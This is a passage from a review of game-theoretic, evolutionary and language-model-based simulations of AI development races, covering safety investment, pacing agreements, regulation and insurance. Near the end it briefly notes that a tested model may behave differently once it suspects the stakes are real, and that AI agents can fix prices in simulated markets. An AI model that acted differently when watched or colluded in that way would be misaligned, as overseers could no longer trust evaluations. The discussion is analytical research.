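Arriving a month later would reduce a lab's expected value by about 0.25 percent because later income is worth less, and by another 2.5 percent because its odds of winning would fall. If only one lab slows down, the accumulated hazard falls by a third as much as if all three did. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if a month's delay by all three would lower the accumulated hazard by at least 0.083. A common rule that slows all three labs leaves their odds unchanged, so adding a month is worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.0025, about one thirty-third of the reduction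 a racing lab requires.

| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
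| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is an input, because Gan chose the strength of the competition to produce that behaviour in racing labs, and the other rows are results. Under the common rule, the precise probability is 5.8 percent. It falls to 4.1 percent if every lab must also spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety. The same safety requirement without a limit on speed leaves a racing risk of 54 percent, partly because the labs respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research.

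Labs still do some research when its share of computing power is 0.06 percent. Computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, so by the end that share is more than a lab's entire stock at the beginning. The rule maximises the labs' joint value and ignores everyone else, including the people a catastrophe would harm and the customers who would have to wait for better AI. It therefore does not show what speed would be best for society.

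In Gan's model, labs race because there is a prize for arriving early and because each lab ignores the damage its speed could do to the others. Removing only the prize lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent. If labs keep the prize but count the full damage, the risk falls to 33 percent. Either change removes most of the risk because the two factors multiply each other.

One lab acting alone achieves much less. If it cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent and the risk is still 57 percent. Full openness works as well as the common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all would share the same frontier, so none could get ahead and each would take into account the whole hazard that its research adds. Gan notes that real releases come late, omit private research and also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

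Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The signatories commit to internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit development speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. Audits could reduce risk by increasing safety work or making it more productive, but in the model labs respond to more productive safety research by speeding up, which cancels roughly 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

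This conclusion depends partly on the assumption that each lab fixes its research share in advance. A lab that does this cannot promise to go slowly for as long as its rivals do, so the model excludes the kind of agreement that Hassabis and Amodei had in mind.

### When restraint can last

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allow this kind of conditional restraint. Two firms can change their speed of development at any moment, from a complete pause to a top speed of 1, and each sees what the other has built. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, the hazard rises or stays the same as the gap widens. Pacing means advancing at the same speed as safety research.

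In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. They summarise the danger of a race by its effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give the race the same value as the actual, changing hazard does. When α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the outcome depends on two cut-offs.

- Below an effective hazard of (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5, both firms prefer a race to pacing, because the extra profit growth outweighs the danger. Permanent pacing cannot last.
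- Between 0.5 and (1 − g)α, or 1.0, both firms prefer pacing, but racing is also an equilibrium, because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth while its rival carries on.
- Above 1.0, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races, so perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the current state of the race.

Between the cut-offs, firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever if the other stops pacing. Greater danger, faster safety research and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. The firms in this model care only about lost profits, so firms that also cared about human lives would find pacing worthwhile at lower levels of danger.

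Secrecy weakens the threat by delaying the rival's response. Suppose a firm can develop a model internally for six months before its rival sees it. With g at 0.5, secretly going at top speed gains the firm a lead worth three months of top-speed progress before the rival can respond. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive, but pacing is an equilibrium whatever the delay if the effective hazard is above the upper cut-off. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay. Audits like those in the White House Accord might therefore slow a race after all if the findings reached rivals, but the accord does not require companies to publish them.

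### Deploying first in spite of the danger

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first released in December 2025) is much more pessimistic. Two countries must decide whether to deploy a finished but possibly unsafe AI. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and each country loses 500 in a disaster. A country that deploys first can expect 50 − 250 − 10, a loss of 210. If it waits and its rival deploys, it gets no prize but still faces the risk of disaster, so it expects to lose 250. It therefore deploys, although it expects to lose heavily.

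A worse disaster does not change the decision. If the harm from disaster is 5,000, a country expects to lose 2,460 by deploying and 2,500 by not deploying, so deploying is still better by 40. The harm counts equally in both expected losses and cancels out when they are compared. Countries deploy at an expected loss across a range of prizes that Tan calls the "suicide region". In the original example, this range runs from 20 to 520, and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

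The cancellation occurs only if the rival is certain to deploy an AI that is just as likely to fail. If nobody deploys, neither country loses anything. In the example, a country should therefore deploy only if it is at least 84 percent sure that its rival would deploy if it did not. With the worse disaster, it would need to be more than 98 percent sure. A larger danger therefore encourages restraint once there is a real chance that the rival will hold back. Tan's result applies best to the last moments of a race between countries that no longer expect each other to hold back.

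Tan contrasts the pre-emption model with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. In that study, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first, as in the more dangerous version of the opening example. Tan argues that the results differ because the RAND model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, while the pre-emption model describes countries already in one.

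The incentive to race also depends on how much the winner gains. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a country a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. It assumes a racing country achieves a safety level of 0.85. If a disaster has a payoff of zero, a country that races can expect at most 0.85, even if it is certain to win. Two equal countries under a moratorium can each expect 1 − W/2. When W is below 0.3, the moratorium is therefore better for both, and neither has a reason to break it.

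Tan proposes changing the payoffs directly. A developer could put up a deposit that it would lose if it deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate. To correct the incentive fully, the deposit would have to be twice what the disaster would cost one country, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize. In the example above, the loser would need 49 percent of it, so the winner would keep little advantage. Tan expects that a limited AI disaster would slow the race only if it led governments to adopt measures like these.

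### Where the models disagree

In most of these models, more rivals make a race more dangerous, but for different reasons. In Gan's, each new lab raises the others' hurdle for slowing down, because there is one more competitor to take the prize from and each lab accounts for a smaller part of the total hazard. If each additional lab instead adds a hazard of its own, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divides a fixed pool of resources among firms. Splitting it among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, and above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

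Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches the opposite conclusion about ordinary accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. Competition among the businesses that use an AI model generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The conclusions differ because a travel agency bears the cost of its own accidents, so a safer chatbot gives it an advantage over its competitors, whereas in the race models a catastrophe ruins everyone, so safety gives no competitive advantage. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so the result is not evidence that competition would reduce them.

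Openness increases danger in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model and reduces it in Gan's because openness refers to something different in each. In the 2013 model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, but each keeps its own technology. When two teams are nearly equal, either could win by cutting safety a little, so the safety level approaches zero. In Gan's model, labs share their technology, and none can get ahead by taking more risks. A late release that helps rivals catch up without making them equal fits neither case, but in the 2013 model the smaller lead would increase the danger.

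The models also differ on whether rivals should be able to see each other's capabilities. In the 2013 model, seeing a rival's capabilities can only show a developer whether a risk is worth taking, because nobody can respond afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, so visibility makes cheating less profitable. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both sides know that neither is close to deployment. Near the end of the race, however, monitoring could set off a sprint, because a country that sees its rival about to win has nothing to gain from later retaliation.

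Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models a race between firms in which stopping is irreversible. If firms learn immediately when a rival stops, they all stop by the point at which the danger outweighs the gain from further progress. If they learn too slowly, they may race forever, which makes disaster certain. At intermediate speeds, each firm is tempted to let its rival stop first and follow only after confirmation. Better monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, although still better monitoring restores it. A verification system for an AI agreement would need to be fast as well as accurate, and it would work better if companies could resume after a pause.

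### Are developers rational, and do they agree about the danger?

In most of these models, every developer is rational and knows that the others are. Fudenberg and Koh relaxed this assumption in *Racing to Ruin* by letting each firm suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. In the case they study, each firm would prefer to stop at once if the other did too. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both are rational. With moderate trust, they could either stop immediately or race forever. With high trust, two rational firms have only a small chance of racing forever, and halving the odds of an irrational rival cuts that chance to about a quarter of its previous value. A few reckless public statements by a company could therefore do damage by reducing its rival's trust, even if the company did not mean them.

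The assumption that everyone agrees about the danger matters at least as much. If the follower in the earlier race, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, believes that cutting safety is only half as dangerous as it really is, it will want to overtake whenever it can. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.2, where the follower could not win even with no safety. This raises the risk from 60 to 80 percent, even though the follower never builds the AI.

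Tan examines a different disagreement, in which each country thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, though at least one must be wrong. Each country then expects less harm if it deploys first, so the danger no longer cancels out of its decision. A country that gives its own AI a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 40 percent has an extra reason to deploy first, equal to a tenth of the harm a disaster would do. The worse it expects a disaster to be, the more eager it is to deploy first.

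Developers who think the danger is small may race even without pressure from a rival. When Gan lowered the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 10 percent, labs exceeded the assumed racing speed even without a prize for arriving first, because they wanted to profit sooner and disregarded each other's losses. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms facing a low enough hazard prefer both racing to both pacing themselves. Such firms would see no benefit in an agreement to slow down unless they came to think the danger was greater.

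*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Domingos and Han that tested how people behave in a simple AI race. In each round, two players each chose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more. The race ended at random after at least five rounds, and the player ahead won a prize of 100. But the winner could lose all its earnings in a setback, which was more likely the more often it had chosen unsafe development. For a winner that had always chosen unsafe development, the probability of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

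A model in which players imitate successful strategies predicted a clear change between the two riskier versions. The most common strategy would be to start unsafe and then copy the rival in the 60 percent version, but to start safe and then copy in the 90 percent version. The experiment found no clear difference between the two versions. Exploratory analyses instead linked people's later choices to the rival's last move, whether they were ahead or behind, and their own first move.

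The setback in this game affected only the winner, so the experiment does not show how people respond to a disaster that everyone shares. Company boards may also behave differently from experimental subjects. But the results give little support to the idea that players adjust their caution precisely to the level of risk, as they do in the equilibrium models. If developers behave more like the people in the experiment, persuading them that a high risk is even higher may achieve less than getting them to start cautiously.

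## Agent-based and evolutionary models of many actors

Game theory works well for two or three far-sighted rivals. It is harder to apply to hundreds of developers who differ in size, compete with some firms but not others, and often copy whatever has worked for someone else. Agent-based models, such as Schelling's model of segregation, represent each actor individually.

### The parts of a simulation

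An agent-based model consists of agents whose states can change, rules they use to make decisions, a network that determines which agents interact, and an order in which events happen. It usually includes randomness, so modellers run the simulation many times and study the spread of outcomes.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates populations of 100 to 1,024 developers competing to be first with a powerful AI. Each developer either takes safety precautions or skips them to go faster. In every step, each developer races all its neighbours on a network and adds up its earnings. The simulation then picks a developer and one of its neighbours at random, and the more the neighbour has earned, the more likely the developer is to copy its strategy.

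Descriptions of simulations often leave out important details, such as whether the agents act in turn or all at once. In 2006 a group of ecologists led by Volker Grimm proposed a standard format to prevent this, the ODD (overview, design concepts and details) protocol, which has seven headings. The table applies these headings to the simulated race.

| ODD heading | Entry for the race |
|---|---|
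| Purpose and patterns | To find out whether it matters for safety that some developers have many more rivals than others; no real-world pattern to reproduce |
| Entities, state variables and scales | Developers, each with a strategy (safe or unsafe) and its current earnings |
| Process overview and scheduling | Everyone races their neighbours, then one developer may copy one neighbour |
| Design concepts | Developers learn by imitation and see only their neighbours' earnings; chance decides who compares with whom |
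| Initialisation | Random strategies |
| Input data | None |
| Submodels | The formulas for earnings and for copying |

With these entries and the formulas, someone else could rebuild the model and check the results. They could also change a single item. Cimpeanu and colleagues changed the schedule so that all developers updated at once, and got similar results. But the protocol only covers how a model is described, so a fully documented model can still have unrealistic rules.

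Simulation is worth the extra work when actors differ in ways that matter, when they deal mainly with their neighbours, or when an early chance event can permanently change the outcome. If none of this affects the answer, an equation for the average developer gives the same result and shows more clearly where it comes from. In one version of their model, Cimpeanu and colleagues put developers on a square grid, where each competed only with its four nearest neighbours. The results were almost the same as when everyone competed with everyone, a case that equations already covered. Each rule added to a simulation also needs numbers, and a modeller who can adjust enough of them can produce nearly any outcome.

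### Copying what succeeds

The copying rule comes from evolutionary game theory. Biologists developed the theory to explain animal behaviour without assuming that animals reason: a strategy that earns more leaves more offspring. In the social version, it attracts more imitators. An actor that compares itself with another switches to the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(β × (own earnings − other's earnings))),

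where β measures how much earnings matter. If β is 0, the actor in effect tosses a coin. If β is 1, it copies someone who earned 2 more with a probability of 88 percent, and someone who earned 2 less with a probability of 12 percent. Many versions also let actors switch at random now and then, so that no strategy disappears for good.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, designed the race that Cimpeanu and colleagues later put on networks. A developer that always works safely needs W rounds to win a prize B. One that never works safely is s times as fast but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its earnings. Each round also brings in some profit, which hardly matters if the prize is large and near. The table gives a developer's average earnings per round, in units of B/W, when this profit is negligible.

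| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p)/2 |

Two safe developers finish together and split the prize. An unsafe developer finishes s times as fast as a safe one and always takes the whole prize, but keeps it only with probability 1 − p. Two unsafe developers split the prize and face the same risk of losing it.

If everyone is safe, each developer earns 1/2, and if everyone is unsafe, each earns s(1 − p)/2. Caution is therefore better for all of them if s(1 − p) is below 1, which means

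p > 1 − 1/s.

To see whether caution will spread, imagine that half the developers are safe and half are unsafe, so that each meets both kinds equally often. Adding up each row of the table shows that safe developers earn more, and so attract more imitators, only if 1/2 is greater than 3s(1 − p)/2. This gives

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

A new strategy starts with a single developer who switches to it at random. In a large population, the strategy that earns more at an even split is more likely than the other to take over from such a start, so an even split is the right test.

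If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, all developers would be better off if they all worked safely, but imitation spreads unsafe work. At a risk of 60 percent, for example, developers again face a prisoner's dilemma. A safe developer earns 0.5 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer earns 0.6 against a safe rival and 0.3 against an unsafe one.

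Higher in the gap, the outcome depends on history. At a risk of 70 percent, an unsafe developer earns only 0.45 against a safe one, so a population of only safe developers is an equilibrium. A population of only unsafe developers is also an equilibrium. Safe developers earn more on average only if they make up at least 82 percent of the population, and below that level their numbers tend to shrink. Unlike an ordinary equilibrium analysis, the evolutionary model therefore shows that the unsafe equilibrium is much easier to reach.

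More competitors widen the gap. With N developers in each race, the upper threshold becomes

1 − 1/(s × N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)),

and the lower one stays where it was. With five developers the upper threshold is 94 percent, because a single unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the others. Nor does it help if some developers start safe and then copy their rival's last move, a strategy that sustains cooperation in many repeated games. In this race, one slow round is enough to lose.

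The lower threshold is based only on the developers' own earnings. If every disaster also caused outsiders nine times the developer's losses, caution would be better for society above a risk of 3.3 percent instead of 33 percent. The upper threshold would remain at 78 percent, because developers would still copy whoever earned most. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which a disaster wiped out some or all of a safe rival's earnings. The thresholds did not change when the prize was large and near, since a safe developer that has lost the race has almost no earnings to lose.

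The model also assumes that imitators can see the risk, since they respond to average earnings, which include losses from disasters. If a catastrophe can happen only once, real developers would see only the races that had gone well so far. Unsafe work would then look 1.5 times as profitable whatever the true risk, and could spread even where the model predicts caution.

### Well-connected developers

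In many industries, a few firms compete in dozens of markets and most compete in one or two. Cimpeanu and colleagues modelled this pattern with scale-free networks, in which most developers have a handful of links and a few hubs have many. On these networks, unsafe work became much less common in the gap between the thresholds, especially if a developer's neighbours were also linked to each other.

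This is probably because hubs take part in more races, so they earn more in total and their neighbours copy them. An unsafe hub soon competes against unsafe imitators, and at a risk of 60 percent it earns only 0.3 from each of those races, whereas a safe hub earns 0.5 from each race against safe imitators.

The benefit of hubs depends on the assumption that developers copy the one with the highest total earnings rather than the one with the best return per race. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, as if every link had a cost, the results were nearly the same as in a population without hubs. The simulation used no data on how AI companies behave.

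Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. When a large prize was within reach and the risk of disaster was 50 percent, converting the best-connected developers moved much of the population towards caution, and converting others after that added little. When the prize was remote, making the single best-connected developer safe was usually enough to make all 1,000 safe. A regulator with few staff might therefore do best to concentrate on the leading companies. But that one developer also made the others safe even when the risk was so low that everyone would have earned more from unsafe work. The simulation also fits the wider AI industry better than the frontier, where a handful of companies compete and have no crowd of small imitators to influence.

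### When regulation backfires

The 2019 model includes a simple form of regulation. In each round, an unsafe developer may get caught, and then customers reject its product and it loses that round's profit. If a large prize is near, this penalty has almost no effect because the profit is tiny compared with the prize, and the chance of getting caught does not appear in either threshold. To have an effect, a regulator would have to slow unsafe developers down or threaten the prize itself.

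If the prize is far off, developers care mainly about the profit from each round, and monitoring has a strong effect. Suppose each round's market is worth 4, precautions cost 1, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. Without monitoring, unsafe work spreads and each developer earns 1.6 a round. If unsafe developers are caught half the time, safe work spreads and each developer earns 1 a round.

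Han and colleagues treat this as a loss of social welfare and conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking. But they measure welfare as the average earnings of developers, which leaves out customers and bystanders. The result is therefore not an argument against monitoring AI systems that could harm those groups.

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model developers that can punish one another for unsafe work. A punisher works safely and, once it has seen a rival work unsafely, slows that rival down, which also slows its own work somewhat. In practice, it might report the rival to the authorities or refuse to collaborate with it.

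Punishment can work even if it halts both the punisher and its target, so that neither ever wins. An unsafe developer then gains nothing from meeting a punisher, and the comparison at an even split is between 1/2 for punishers and s(1 − p)/2 for unsafe developers. Punishers therefore have the advantage as soon as caution is better for all, which closes the gap. Mutual sabotage on this scale between real companies or countries would carry its own dangers, which the model leaves out.

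A rewarder helps safe rivals go faster. If it adds 1 to a safe partner's speed and gives up 0.5 of its own, the upper threshold falls from 78 to 67 percent. Rewarders stay rare because safe developers that accept help without giving any do better, but even a few rewarders make it easier for caution to spread. For most combinations of speed given up and effect on the other developer's speed, punishment reduced unsafe work in the gap at least as much as rewards did.

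Punishment backfires when the risk is low. At a risk of 10 percent, a population of unsafe developers earns 35 percent more than a population of safe ones. But a safe developer that can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it sharply, with little harm to itself, will overtake the rival and win. Others then copy the punisher, so caution spreads even though developers earn less. Rewards did not have this effect, so the 2020 paper recommends rewards when the level of risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high. This advice again leaves out harm to outsiders. If a catastrophe could harm them, too little caution would do far more damage than too much, which is a reason to prefer sanctions even when the risk is uncertain.

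Most such models assume that the winner takes everything, according to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). The review mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal to share extraordinary AI profits more broadly, as one way the race could differ. By the same arithmetic as before, if the winner had to give the loser a quarter of the prize, the upper threshold would fall from 78 to 67 percent. An equal split would close the gap between the two thresholds.

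The review also notes that there have been few attempts to quantify the effects of regulation. In the race models described here, regulation is a fixed probability or a developer's own strategy. None includes a regulator that decides what to inspect, learns from its mistakes or gives in to lobbying.

### People in the same race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) is the full report of the race experiment described earlier. Of the 471 participants recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies research subjects, 340 completed the experiment. Participants played online in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5.

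In each round, both players earned 1 point if both chose the safe option and 2 points if both chose the unsafe one. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a game lasted nine rounds on average. The prize of 100 points was worth £2, and tied players split it. The winner's risk of a setback was the maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe.

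Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe could expect 61 points each in the 10 percent version, 27 in the 60 percent version and 7 in the 90 percent version. In the two riskier versions, both players were therefore much better off if both were always safe.

From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time in both of these versions, although Fernández Domingos and Han had registered the prediction that people would be safer in the 90 percent version. They had also predicted that participants' general attitude to risk, which they measured by having each participant choose one of six gambles, would influence their choices, but it did not predict their behaviour.

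The researchers added the 10 percent version later, after noticing that many people started by choosing unsafe development and then responded to their rival. In that version, participants chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time. Even this modest difference is uncertain, because the three versions ran at different times with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the participants analysed in the 10 percent version and 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The difference in unsafe choices was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that allowed for nationality, sex, age, attitude to risk and the influence of paired players on each other.

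The rival's last move was the clearest influence on participants' later choices. If that move was unsafe, the odds that a participant would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high. A participant's own first move was a weaker predictor.

The evidence for the effect named in the paper's title is weaker. In the simpler regressions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. Falling behind predicted unsafe choices only in the regressions that let the effect of position depend on the previous moves, and mainly after rounds in which both players had been safe. Only one of the two main regressions of this kind gave a statistically significant result. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect had the opposite sign. Pham and colleagues, using the same data, found that players took fewer risks when they were ahead, so the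 result depends on how the analyst sets up the comparison. Each choice also depends on everything the pair has done before, so these exploratory analyses can't establish causation.

Fernández Domingos and Han compared these results with an imitation model that has four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and the two that copy the rival's last move but start differently. They chose these strategies partly because of what they had seen in the data. The table uses figures reported by Pham and colleagues to compare the participants' choices with the model's predictions when earnings strongly affect whom actors copy (β = 2).

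| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices by participants | Unsafe choices in the model | Most common strategy in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 99.2% | Always unsafe |
| 60% | 56% | 98.0% | Start unsafe, then copy |
| 90% | 56% | 1.9% | Start safe, then copy |

The model predicts near-universal caution at 90 percent partly because a player can lose this game without facing a setback. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who starts safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind to the end. That player wins no prize but faces no setback and keeps about 17 points, whereas being unsafe from the start would bring only 7. Participants may not have worked this out, or they may have cared more about winning than about points.

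The model came much closer with β at 0.01 and a 5 percent chance of switching at random, and it reproduced the direction of the results, with more unsafe choices in the 10 percent version and little difference between the other two. But at that β, a simulated player is only 55 percent likely to copy someone who earned 20 points more. The fit improved because the simulated players were much less sensitive to earnings, so the better fit gives little support to the idea that people copy higher earners.

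Participants also varied widely around the average. Pham and colleagues sorted them into four rough groups. Half started aggressively and then responded to their rival, and 39 percent started cautiously. About 6 percent took risks to catch up, and another 6 percent or so stuck to their own course. The groups overlap a good deal, but a model in which one strategy takes over almost the whole population does not capture these differences.

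### Pabo's 34 agents

Pabo (2025), in *Cognitive Scaffolds for a Human Future*, uses the term "agent-based model" differently, for an analysis of AI and American democracy that involves no computer simulation. Pabo divides society into 34 groups, including investors, big technology companies, middle-skill workers, judges, criminals, voters and regulators, with robots and AI systems together forming one more group. The basic rule is that each group pursues its own immediate interests and rarely considers society as a whole.

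Pabo describes how each group is likely to behave over the next few years, thinks through how its actions change conditions for the others, and then looks for larger patterns. For example, investors' money speeds up AI development, which makes the regulators' job harder. To test a policy, the analyst asks how each group would respond to it. For a proposal to give AI systems legal rights, Pabo's analysis suggested years of conflicting court rulings and competition between people and machines that most people would lose.

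Pabo's main result is that AI poses severe risks to democratic government. Pabo expects AI to widen inequality and change society faster than voters and lawmakers can follow. Much of AI's power would be wasted as AI-assisted attacks met AI-assisted defences in politics, business, crime and war. Pabo's central conclusion is that AI will benefit society only if the good side effects of selfish action outweigh the bad ones.

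The model's central conclusion is already contained in its rule that everyone acts selfishly, although Pabo writes that the model avoids any bias about its final conclusions. Under that rule, any benefit to others is by definition a side effect, and the only question left is whether the good side effects outweigh the bad. Several of the more specific results are also inputs. The entry on political leaders assumes that they will find it almost impossible to push back against big technology companies, and the entry on billionaires already raises the danger of oligarchy. An analysis that starts from these entries will naturally find weak regulation and a threat to democracy.

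The effort wasted on attack and defence is closer to a real finding, because it arises from how several groups respond to one another. But without numbers, the analysis can't show how large the waste would be or whether it would exceed the benefits Pabo expects in medicine and energy.

Pabo covers part of the ODD protocol by giving a purpose, a list of agents and a verbal account of what they do. It has no formulas, schedule or record of how each agent's state changes, so another analyst could repeat the reasoning but could not rerun the simulation. The report calls the approach qualitative, argues that society is too complex for a formal mathematical treatment, and invites readers to change the groups and their behaviour. Pabo could be useful as a checklist of who might react to a new AI policy.

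The race models also assume selfishness, but their thresholds of 33 and 78 percent could not have been found without calculation. Anyone can also change a rule and see what happens. In Cimpeanu and colleagues' simulation, making a few well-connected developers always act safely changed how most of the others behaved. Readers would have to rely on judgment to decide whether a few public-spirited companies or regulators would change Pabo's conclusions.

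## Simulations whose agents are language models

The race simulations need a formula for when one developer copies another, and Pabo relied on judgment to predict how each group would react. A third option is to let a language model decide what each simulated actor does. Researchers call such an actor a generative agent. It can haggle, lie, draft a law or change its mind about a rival without the modeller programming any of this. But nobody can read the rule it follows, because the rule is encoded in the billions of numbers that make up the language model.

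### How a generative agent works

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes Concordia, a software library for building such simulations. Suppose a modeller uses it to simulate the imaginary AI company deciding on a release, with one agent playing Alice, the head of the release committee.

Everything Alice observes goes into a long-term memory as a list of sentences. Before each decision, small programs called components search this memory and write short summaries. One component describes who Alice is, another her current plan, and another what has just happened. A component can also be ordinary code, such as a counter of the days left until launch. The summaries together form a prompt, which ends by asking what Alice will do next. In symbols, the action is a random draw

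a ~ p(· | f(z)),

where z is the set of summaries, f joins them into a prompt, and p gives the language model's probabilities for each possible answer. Because the draw is random, the same Alice may act differently in a second run.

The answer might be that Alice withdraws the model until the safety team has tested the latest version. This is only an attempt, and another program, the Game Master, decides what happens, like the referee in a tabletop role-playing game. The Game Master usually relies on a language model too, but it also tracks quantities that must stay consistent, such as money or votes, and can reject a purchase that an agent can't afford. Here it might rule that the engineers close access at once but a cloud reseller takes two more days to do so. It then tells each agent only what that agent could have noticed, and the next round begins.

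The modeller's assumptions therefore enter the simulation through the Game Master as well as the agents. If the Game Master's language model only produces outcomes in which resellers obey instructions, the simulation will never reveal the risk of disobedience.

Concordia's design builds on a theory that people choose actions by asking what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what that kind of person does in that kind of situation. Vezhnevets and colleagues hypothesise that a language model can answer these questions fairly realistically because it has learned from a large amount of human writing.

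### Stand-ins and samples

That hypothesis matters only when the agents represent people. Researchers use these simulations for two purposes that are easy to confuse. In some, language models stand in for people, companies or governments. In others, the system under study is itself a group of AI agents, such as assistants that negotiate for their users, so the simulation runs the same kind of agents that researchers want to study.

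When language models are stand-ins for people, a result applies to the real world only if the models behave as the people would and the simulated setting resembles the real one. When the models are samples of the AI systems being studied, the first condition holds automatically for the model tested. If two copies of a commercial model fix prices in a simulated market, that model can fix prices, whether or not it behaves like a human trader.

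The test setting can still mislead researchers. Five agents in a test may behave differently from five million that deal with one another every day. Nothing real is at stake in the test, and a model that suspects this may act differently when the stakes are real. Companies also replace their models within months, so the models tested are soon out of date.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Concordia Contest, which illustrates these limits. In the 2024 contest, 25 teams built agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in situations such as haggling, a strike, and an alliance between two villages. All the teams used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote only the program around it. The average score was 0.43 out of 1, and scores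 were lower in scenarios that called for persuasion or for discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios than in the hidden ones used for the final evaluation. An agent whose cooperation doesn't carry over from one simulation to the next is unlikely to cooperate reliably in the real world. However, the model was small even for 2024, so the low average is poor evidence about today's best models.

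### Simulated firms and AI insurance

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to study whether insurance against AI failures would make companies more willing to adopt AI. The simulation has 300 firms in 11 sectors, four AI vendors, four private insurers and a backstop insurer. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, makes the firms' decisions and negotiates for them, using information about each firm's finances, contracts, past losses and neighbours. The researchers ran the 300-day simulation three times with insurance and three times without, in pairs with matched random starting conditions.

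At the end, 84.4 percent of firms were using AI in the runs with insurance, compared with 75.0 percent in the runs without it. Thirteen firms went bankrupt across the three runs without insurance, an average of 4.33 per run, and four went bankrupt across the three runs with it, an average of 1.33.

The failures in this simulation are better supported by evidence than the managers' decisions, because they came from a real AI agent. The agent carried out about 68,000 office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, in an isolated test environment, and a checking program recorded its mistakes and rule violations. But fixed rules then converted the mistakes into financial losses, and a language model predicted how managers would respond.

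Yuan and colleagues compared the firms' behaviour with economic theory, but one of their checks could hardly have failed. They tested whether firms have limited attention, and found that the firms considered three of the four vendors in every decision. The program shows each firm exactly three vendors, so this result is useful confirmation that the software works as intended, but it is not evidence about managers.

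The simulation also holds moral hazard constant, so it can't show whether insured firms would become careless with AI. This is a concern for anyone who wants insurance to make AI safer. More adoption would not be worth it if it raised the chance of a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover.

### AI agents that write their own laws

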